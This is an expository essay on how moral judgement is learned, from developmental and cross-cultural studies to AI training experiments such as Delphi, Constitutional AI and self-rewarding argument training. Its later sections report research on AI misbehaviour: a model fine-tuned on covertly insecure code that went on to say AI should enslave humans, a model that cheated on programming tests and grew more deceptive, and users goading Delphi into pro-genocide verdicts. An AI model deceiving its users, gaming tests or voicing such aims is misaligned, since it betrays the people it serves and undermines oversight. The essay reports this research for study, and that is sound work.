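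*Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, uses the size principle to explain why people read rules more narrowly than a utilitarian would. A utilitarian rule about broken toys would require a child to minimise the number of broken toys, whoever breaks them. The narrower rule forbids her only to break them herself. If she hears children scolded only for breaking things, and never for standing by while a toy gets broken, the size principle favours the narrower rule. She would then distinguish doing from allowing, although nobody had explained the distinction to her and she wasn't born with it.

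In one of their experiments, people saw a single example of someone breaking an unfamiliar rule by deliberately causing an outcome. They inferred from it that the rule prohibited causing the outcome but not letting it happen. With one example, though, the size principle favours a rule half as wide over the wider one by only 2 to 1, so people must have expected the narrow kind of rule before they saw the example.

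A nativist would say that this expectation is inborn. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learned it. Most rules people encounter forbid doing something, so they come to expect that the next rule will too. Similarly, someone who has only seen bags whose marbles are all one colour will guess the colour of a whole new bag from one marble. Since the participants had already learned thousands of rules, the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

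In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the approach to what people assume about acts that no rule mentions. A child who knows only that she may not play in the living room must guess whether she may play in the garage. If adults mostly teach by listing what is forbidden, she can reasonably infer that the rest is allowed. Nichols and Gerald Gaus found that adults who learned prohibitions tended to assume that anything else was allowed, while those who learned permissions tended to assume that anything else was forbidden.

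The size principle applies only if the examples are a fair sample of what the rule covers. Parents may scold children for breaking things mainly because they notice it, and fail to notice the child who stood by. They would then give the same examples whether they had the narrow or the wide rule in mind, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1 however many examples the child heard.

The size principle also gives the wrong answer about the stranger in the street. The pupils had heard four acceptable excuses for breaking a promise, all emergencies involving people they knew. If an exception for acquaintances covers 10 kinds of emergency and one for everybody covers 20, four examples favour the narrower exception by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. A pupil who relied on the principle alone would leave the stranger on the pavement. Most people would help, so they must be using other knowledge as well. They might have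 learned it from other moral lessons, such as being told to help people who fall over in the playground, or they might have been born with some of it.

Nothing in the calculation is specifically human, so if Nichols is right, a machine could learn the same distinctions from the same examples. But like a child, it would need a set of candidate rules to compare. Nativists can argue that the important inborn part is a tendency to consider "causing" and "allowing" and ignore countless stranger ways of sorting the same events.

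### What sixty societies praise

If part of morality is inborn, people everywhere should have it. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 passages that showed how people judged one of these behaviours, they judged it favourably. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of others.

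The records didn't mention all seven kinds of behaviour for every society. People who approve of all seven also still have to decide what to do when two conflict. Ana's brother and a friend who once did her a favour might both need her help on Saturday, and two societies that praise both family loyalty and returning favours could still disagree about whom she should help.

Every society could have come to approve of the same things in at least three ways. People may have inherited the tendency. They may have faced the same problems and found the same solutions, as people in many places separately invented farming. Or the ideas may have spread from one society to another through trade, conquest and missionaries. Curry's team used a set of societies that other researchers had chosen to be culturally distinct, which makes spread between societies a less likely explanation, though missionaries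 had often arrived before the anthropologists. Their study can't separate inherited tendencies from shared solutions. Any group whose members live together has to deal with theft, so a rule against it would probably be universal even if babies were born with no moral ideas.

People in different cultures can also share a preference but differ greatly in how strongly they hold it. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, who played an online game in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one group or another. On the whole, players preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America.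 Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The players chose to take part, and many were young men with internet access, so players from different countries probably resembled one another more than the populations of those countries do. This could have made the countries look more alike than they are. The game also made players favour one group over another. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later found that when people could say that the car should treat two groups equally, most did so for characteristics such as age and sex. Some of the shared preferences may therefore have appeared only because players couldn't choose equal treatment.

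### Accidents and excuses

American and European law usually treats a deliberate wrong as worse than an accident, and many psychologists assumed everyone judges this way. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested this assumption in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), which studied 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a Ukrainian village.

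Participants heard stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some stories, the person acted deliberately or had a motive. In others, the person acted by accident, such as by mistaking someone else's bag for their own, or had a reason not to do it. Participants then judged how bad the act was, whether it deserved punishment and how it would affect the person's reputation.

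Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-step scale were about five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The factor was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Intentions mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. They had no significant overall effect among the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia, or in Yasawa, in Fiji. Yasawa is in a region where anthropologists have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons.

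The researchers also varied why a man hit someone:

| Why he did it | How people judged it, compared with deliberate hitting |
|---|---|
| To defend himself | Much less harshly in virtually every society |
| To reach a bucket and put out a fire | Much less harshly in virtually every society |
| He thought he was stopping a fight, but the others were playing | Much less harshly in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, no less harshly in Yasawa |
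| He had a history of mental illness | Much less harshly in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, no less harshly in Yasawa |
| He believed that hitting weak people was good because it toughened them | No less harshly in any society |

These results are a problem for the more ambitious versions of moral grammar. Nativists have listed both honest mistakes and self-defence as excuses that all normal children come to recognise, but people in Yasawa accepted self-defence and not honest mistakes. They could take a person's reasons into account, since they excused the man who needed the bucket. People everywhere seem able to consider reasons, and their culture seems to affect when they do.

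The last row bears on relativism differently, because nobody excused the man for sincerely holding another moral view. Barrett and colleagues suggested from this that a weak belief in objective morality may be nearly universal. If so, most people reject the idea that morality is only what someone was taught, though they could all be mistaken.

The differences between particular societies are less certain than the overall pattern. About 32 people in each society judged four stories each, and only about 16 of them judged the deliberate or motivated version of any one story. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), thought the study had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. One possible problem is that a villager may not believe a stranger who tells her that a man poisoned the well by accident. If she suspects her neighbours of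 witchcraft, for example, she might have what she considers good reason to doubt it.

### Twins

Twin studies try to separate inheritance from upbringing within one society. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins resemble each other more, researchers attribute the difference to genes:

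heritability = 2 × (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins' answers and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins' answers. If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is 0.3, heritability is 0.4, so genes account for 40% of the variation in answers. The shared home accounts for 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%, and the other 50% comes from separate experiences and inconsistent answers.

The results for moral attitudes conflict. Kevin Smith and his colleagues (2017) found little evidence that people inherit how much weight they give to moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and that people's answers shifted considerably over time. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2022) used a method that separates broad moral concerns from the noise in individual questions, and estimated heritability at 49% for concern about individuals and 66% for concern about the group. The choice of method could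 explain much of the disagreement, because identical twins' answers can hardly match more closely than one person's answers given a week apart, and repeat tests of moral questionnaires have given correlations as low as 0.44.

The calculation assumes that homes and schools treat fraternal twins as similarly as identical ones. If people treat identical twins more alike because they look alike, the calculation will count some of the effect of upbringing as genetic. Genes may also affect moral attitudes indirectly. For example, a child who inherits an anxious temperament might come to value order and obedience without inheriting any moral idea.

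Even a perfect twin study could not show how much of morality is inborn, because twin studies measure heritability, which concerns only differences between people. Genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, yet the heritability of the number of fingers is low, since most people who have fewer lost them in accidents. Similarly, an inborn aversion to cruelty that everybody shared would have no heritability. Twin studies also miss the effect of teaching that all the participants received, so a study of Australian twins can't detect the effect of growing up in Australia.

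### When children begin to differ

Comparing children of different ages in several societies gets around some of these problems, because researchers can see which judgements appear everywhere and which only in some places. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and their colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets, and if that child rejected it, neither got any.

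In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also tended to reject divisions that gave them more, but only in the United States, Canada and Uganda. Children therefore seem to learn or keep an objection to getting less under almost any upbringing, whether because they are born with the tendency or because every child competes for food and attention. The willingness to give up an unfair advantage, which a fair judge would need, seems to depend much more on what a particular society teaches.

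## Training experiments: what models learn when moral judgement is taught by example

Studies of children can't settle how much of morality comes from teaching, partly because nobody has a full record of what any child hears about right and wrong. Researchers who fine-tune a language model know every example they added, and they can train a second copy on different examples and compare the two. But before fine-tuning, the model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

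### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put a program called Delphi online. Visitors described an action, and Delphi replied with a short verdict such as "it's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built Delphi. They later published a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

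The researchers trained Delphi by fine-tuning a language model on 1.7 million examples based on moral judgements by crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including the forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva later used, and some came from the advice column Dear Abby. People had made fewer than 1.7 million judgements. The largest source contained 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 am. The researchers produced more examples from these by turning statements into questions, adding background, and reversing rules so that Delphi could learn to disagree with the reversed versions.

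They then tested Delphi on examples they had held back from training. For comparison, they gave the same tests to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with 30 sample answers in its prompt:

| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the act good, bad or up to the individual? | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Is the act bad or not? | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Is this moral statement right? | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |

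About two-thirds of Delphi's mistakes on the first test came from confusing good acts with merely allowed ones. The 92.8% accuracy that Jiang and colleagues report first is a slightly different measure. It is the share of a sample of Delphi's written verdicts that at least two of three crowdworkers found plausible.

Delphi could also take account of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote by hand, adding or changing details step by step, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time and GPT-3 at best 75.4%. The variety of training examples mattered more than their number. A smaller model trained on a random 1% of the data did better than one trained on the roughly 7% that described bare actions with no context. This makes sense, because a model taught only that breaking promises is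 wrong has no examples from which to learn the exceptions.

But irrelevant details changed Delphi's verdicts too. It rated practising the drums as okay at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but torturing one "if others don't see it" as okay. It rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues note that adding a phrase that usually accompanies good acts to the prompt sometimes led Delphi to rate a wrong act as acceptable.

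Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements, and that the website had a disclaimer within days. People sent Delphi more than four million queries, some clearly meant to make it fail, so we can't tell from its worst answers how common they were.

### Describing morality or prescribing it

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised Delphi soon after it went online. Its developers had called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captured what people think about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues answered that an output such as "it's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to behave. Developers who train a program to give the most common opinion as its answer are in effect treating that opinion as correct.

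They illustrate this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think that treating morality the same way is a category error, because an ox has a weight that anyone can check. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn that discrimination is fine.

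In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues use a very similar example, in which many people guess the number of marbles in a jar. They suggest that combining many judgements may bring us closer to objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise still gives a first approximation of the morality people have constructed. They don't take a side on whether such truths exist. Averaging works for marbles because high and low guesses mostly cancel out, but it can't correct a prejudice that people share.

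The developers' main reply is that someone can report moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their moral views since 1981, and nobody thinks its staff are telling the public what to believe. Going from "most people think this" to "everyone should accept this" would take a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't make. They also say nobody should use Delphi for moral advice.

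The comparison would be fairer if Delphi's answers had been presented like survey results. A survey might show that 70% of Americans disapprove of something, but Delphi's output was "it's wrong", with no indication of whose opinion that was or how many people disagreed. The critics seem to be right on this point, although developers could fix the problem by designing a model to show the range of opinions. Jiang and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

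Talat and colleagues also argued that anyone who wants a consistent moral system shouldn't build it from conflicting opinions. The reply to this objection is better, because philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium also start from conflicting intuitions and then revise them to make them consistent. Contradictory starting points therefore don't rule out a consistent result. However, Delphi's developers acknowledge that it never revised its starting points this way.

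The critics' most lasting objection is about who gets to disagree. People abolished slavery partly by arguing against what most of their neighbours believed. Talat and colleagues say that a model which turns existing opinions into verdicts is like "populism without democracy". Someone whose conduct Delphi judged wrong had nobody to argue with. Users can argue with today's chatbots, but persuading one usually doesn't change the verdict it gives other people.

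Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they were about poor or homeless people or people from places such as North Korea. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%. Some of the first rejections may therefore have described how the world treats people, since the original wording allowed that reading.

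The researchers next took about 78,000 queries that users had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had people correct its answers. Adding these corrections to the training data cut the rejections from 1.3% to 0.7%. The corrections were still examples, but the researchers had chosen them because they already believed that the groups should have equal rights.

### Teaching principles and reasons

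Developers can also train a model on the principles themselves, as in Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answers a question, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind it chose. People write the principles but don't have to judge every case.

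Caputo compares this method with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view of judging, which centres on principles. Other researchers train models on past cases, and he compares their approach with Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy. Two judges can agree that a new case resembles an old one without agreeing on a general theory of why the old one was right. Caputo thinks that models, like courts, need both rules and cases.

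Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but it mostly explains why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in a certain way. One argument for giving reasons is that a model trained to follow a rule may also learn something its developers didn't intend. For example, if developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this would do the person no good, Claude might learn that it is the sort of assistant that protects itself first. It might then act that way on other subjects.

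Several published experiments test parts of this approach. In 2023 Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a single principle, roughly that they should do what is best for humanity. The largest models stopped expressing a wish for power or self-preservation without being given a rule about either. More specific principles still gave better control over particular harms. In 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the text of safety policies and trained them to reason about it before answering. The models also resisted harmful requests in languages and codes that the safety training hadn't covered.

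Can Jin and colleagues (2026) found that long, detailed safety codes improved safety inconsistently in the open models they trained and made the models less helpful. Short codes with worked cases did better. This suggests that examples remain useful even when a developer can state the principle. But none of these three experiments gave two models the same examples and included the reasons for only one of them. An experiment on bad computer code came closer to that comparison.

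### How bad code changed a model's moral answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant wrote code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples discussed ethics. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of such questions, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous activities to a bored user. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

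In a second version, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it to teach a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples also learned to write insecure code, but it gave almost no malicious answers, so the code alone was not responsible for the first model's malice. The first model's examples showed an assistant betraying its users, and adding a legitimate reason for the code changed what the model learned from it.

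This is surprising if we think of the model as learning a rule from a fair sample, because by the size principle, 6,000 examples that are all about code should overwhelmingly favour a narrow rule about code. The model must have started with a strong bias towards something broader. OpenAI researchers led by Miles Wang later found a likely source of that bias. They identified a pattern inside the model that became stronger after this kind of training. The pattern was otherwise most active when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and weakening it made a corrupted model behave better.

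This pattern probably comes from human writing. A character in a novel who secretly sabotages his customers is likely to do other bad things too, so a model that predicts text well has to learn that these traits go together. Language models seem to have learned a rough idea of good and bad character, as well as judgements about individual acts. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar effects, even in very small models, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

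The effect also shows how easily later training can overwrite a model's values, since six thousand examples are a tiny fraction of what GPT-4o had learned from. The models in OpenAI's study were just as easy to repair, needing only a few hundred examples of good behaviour. People's characters don't usually change this fast, and cutting corners at work doesn't lead people to admire dictators. But most of the corrupted GPT-4o's answers were still acceptable, so its values were only loosely connected to one another.

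The reason for a behaviour also mattered in another experiment. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training became more deceptive in other situations. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated, but it mostly did not become more deceptive elsewhere. Parents do something similar when they explain that bluffing is fine in a card game. Both experiments support the idea behind Anthropic's constitution, but they concern permission to do things that would otherwise be wrong. They don't show that fully explaining why promises matter would teach a model to judge broken promises better.

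### A model that rewarded its own arguments

In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to improve moral judgement without giving a model any correct verdicts. They rewarded it for good arguments, on the theory that a model which argues well should also judge well. The training worked like this:

1. A larger model found conflicts between two duties in four classic novels. A logic program checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 conflicts passed.
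2. The small model argued about each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It wrote eight answers each time.
3. The same model compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 56 comparisons for each set of eight. If swapping the order changed which answer it preferred, the pair counted as a tie.
4. The researchers turned these results into a score for each answer, with a penalty for being longer than the others. They then trained the model to produce answers more like the ones that scored above the rest.

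The signal for each answer was

advantage = its own score − average score of the other seven

If an answer scores 0.9 and the other seven average 0.3, its advantage is 0.6. Those scores would give it the same advantage even if all eight answers reached the same terrible conclusion and it scored highest only because it argued for that conclusion best.

The model wasn't a bad judge of arguments at the start. When people strongly preferred one of two arguments, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time, leaving aside pairs on which it couldn't decide. Yet after training, the results were mixed:

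| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator from both sides of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the narrator's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Changed its preference when two arguments swapped places | 29.9% | 38.5% |

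The first and last rows both measure whether the model's choice stays the same when the order of the alternatives changes. The model became more consistent when choosing between options in a dilemma, but less consistent when choosing between two arguments, which was its task as judge during training. Consistency learned in one task may not carry over to another, even a closely related one.

The model's style changed most. It used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" less often, whichever ethical viewpoint it was arguing from. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts does what is easiest, which is to accept whatever the user says and reason from there. If Ana tells it that her brother never really needed help, it will probably give her a firm answer based on that.

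The model was small, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). The researchers trained each version only once, though two variants showed the same split between order and judgement. A bigger model might do better at training itself, although it would still be rewarding itself for arguments and not for being right. A 31-billion-parameter model from the same family left only 10.7% of pairs of arguments undecided, compared with 33.5% for the small model before training.

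### Can a machine learn morality from examples?

Delphi scored 93.5% on held-out examples, which is evidence that a machine can learn to judge new cases from old verdicts. A model that had only memorised its training examples would have done much worse. Language models trained since then handle far longer and subtler cases. Despite the rule-following problem, machines can extend a set of examples roughly as people would, at least in familiar kinds of cases.

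But held-out examples come from the same sources as the training examples, and people have already selected the relevant facts in both. Whoever wrote "killing a bear to save a child" had picked out the one fact that mattered. In real life, Ana's brother would describe the van, the weather, the stairs and an old quarrel, and a listener would have to notice what was important.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what matters in a moral story. The researchers first gave six models short stories from earlier research, and 590 people compared the models' answers with answers from members of the public. The models did as well or better on every measure, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each story. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. On these, several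 models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer the newest, so the gap may have narrowed. The result still shows that success on examples with little irrelevant detail can overstate what a model has learned.

A model can also agree with people by reproducing their mistakes. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system which perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat errors such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. We can catch those errors by working out the answer, but researchers often check moral verdicts against the judgements of the same people who supplied the training data.

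Suppose annotators judge 1,000 cases and share a prejudice that makes them wrong about 100 of them. One model copies them perfectly, and another judges every case correctly:

| | Agrees with the annotators | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| The copier | 100% | 90% |
| The better judge | 90% | 100% |

A developer who chose between the two models by accuracy would pick the one that copied the prejudice. Training the better judge further to raise its score would teach it the same prejudice.

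A model could be a better moral judge than the people it learns from only if it can learn something from their examples that conflicts with some of them. This is possible in theory because people's verdicts often conflict with their principles. A model trained on the writing of a slave society could identify the conflict between slavery and the claim that all men are created equal, as abolitionists did. Constitutional AI already has models criticise their own answers using a principle, and Delphi rejected fewer rights when asked how things should be.

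Finding a contradiction doesn't show which side to give up. A slaveholder could resolve it by deciding that the principle was never meant to cover everyone. The logic program in the DeepMind experiment could likewise prove that two duties conflicted but couldn't determine which mattered more. People aren't given the answer either, but they hear from those a bad rule hurts, and they can be ashamed of having defended it. A language model has only written complaints, and enslaved people had few chances to write them.

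Researchers could test whether a model can reason beyond the moral verdicts it was taught. They could invent a society whose people all say that promises bind everyone equally, but whose verdicts always excuse the rich for breaking them. After training a model on thousands of these verdicts, they could ask it about a rich man who broke a promise to help his brother move house. A model that excused him would have learned what it was taught. If it condemned him and could explain why the earlier verdicts were wrong, it would have done something closer to moral reasoning, though the researchers would have to check that it wasn't just repeating what real people had written about fairness.
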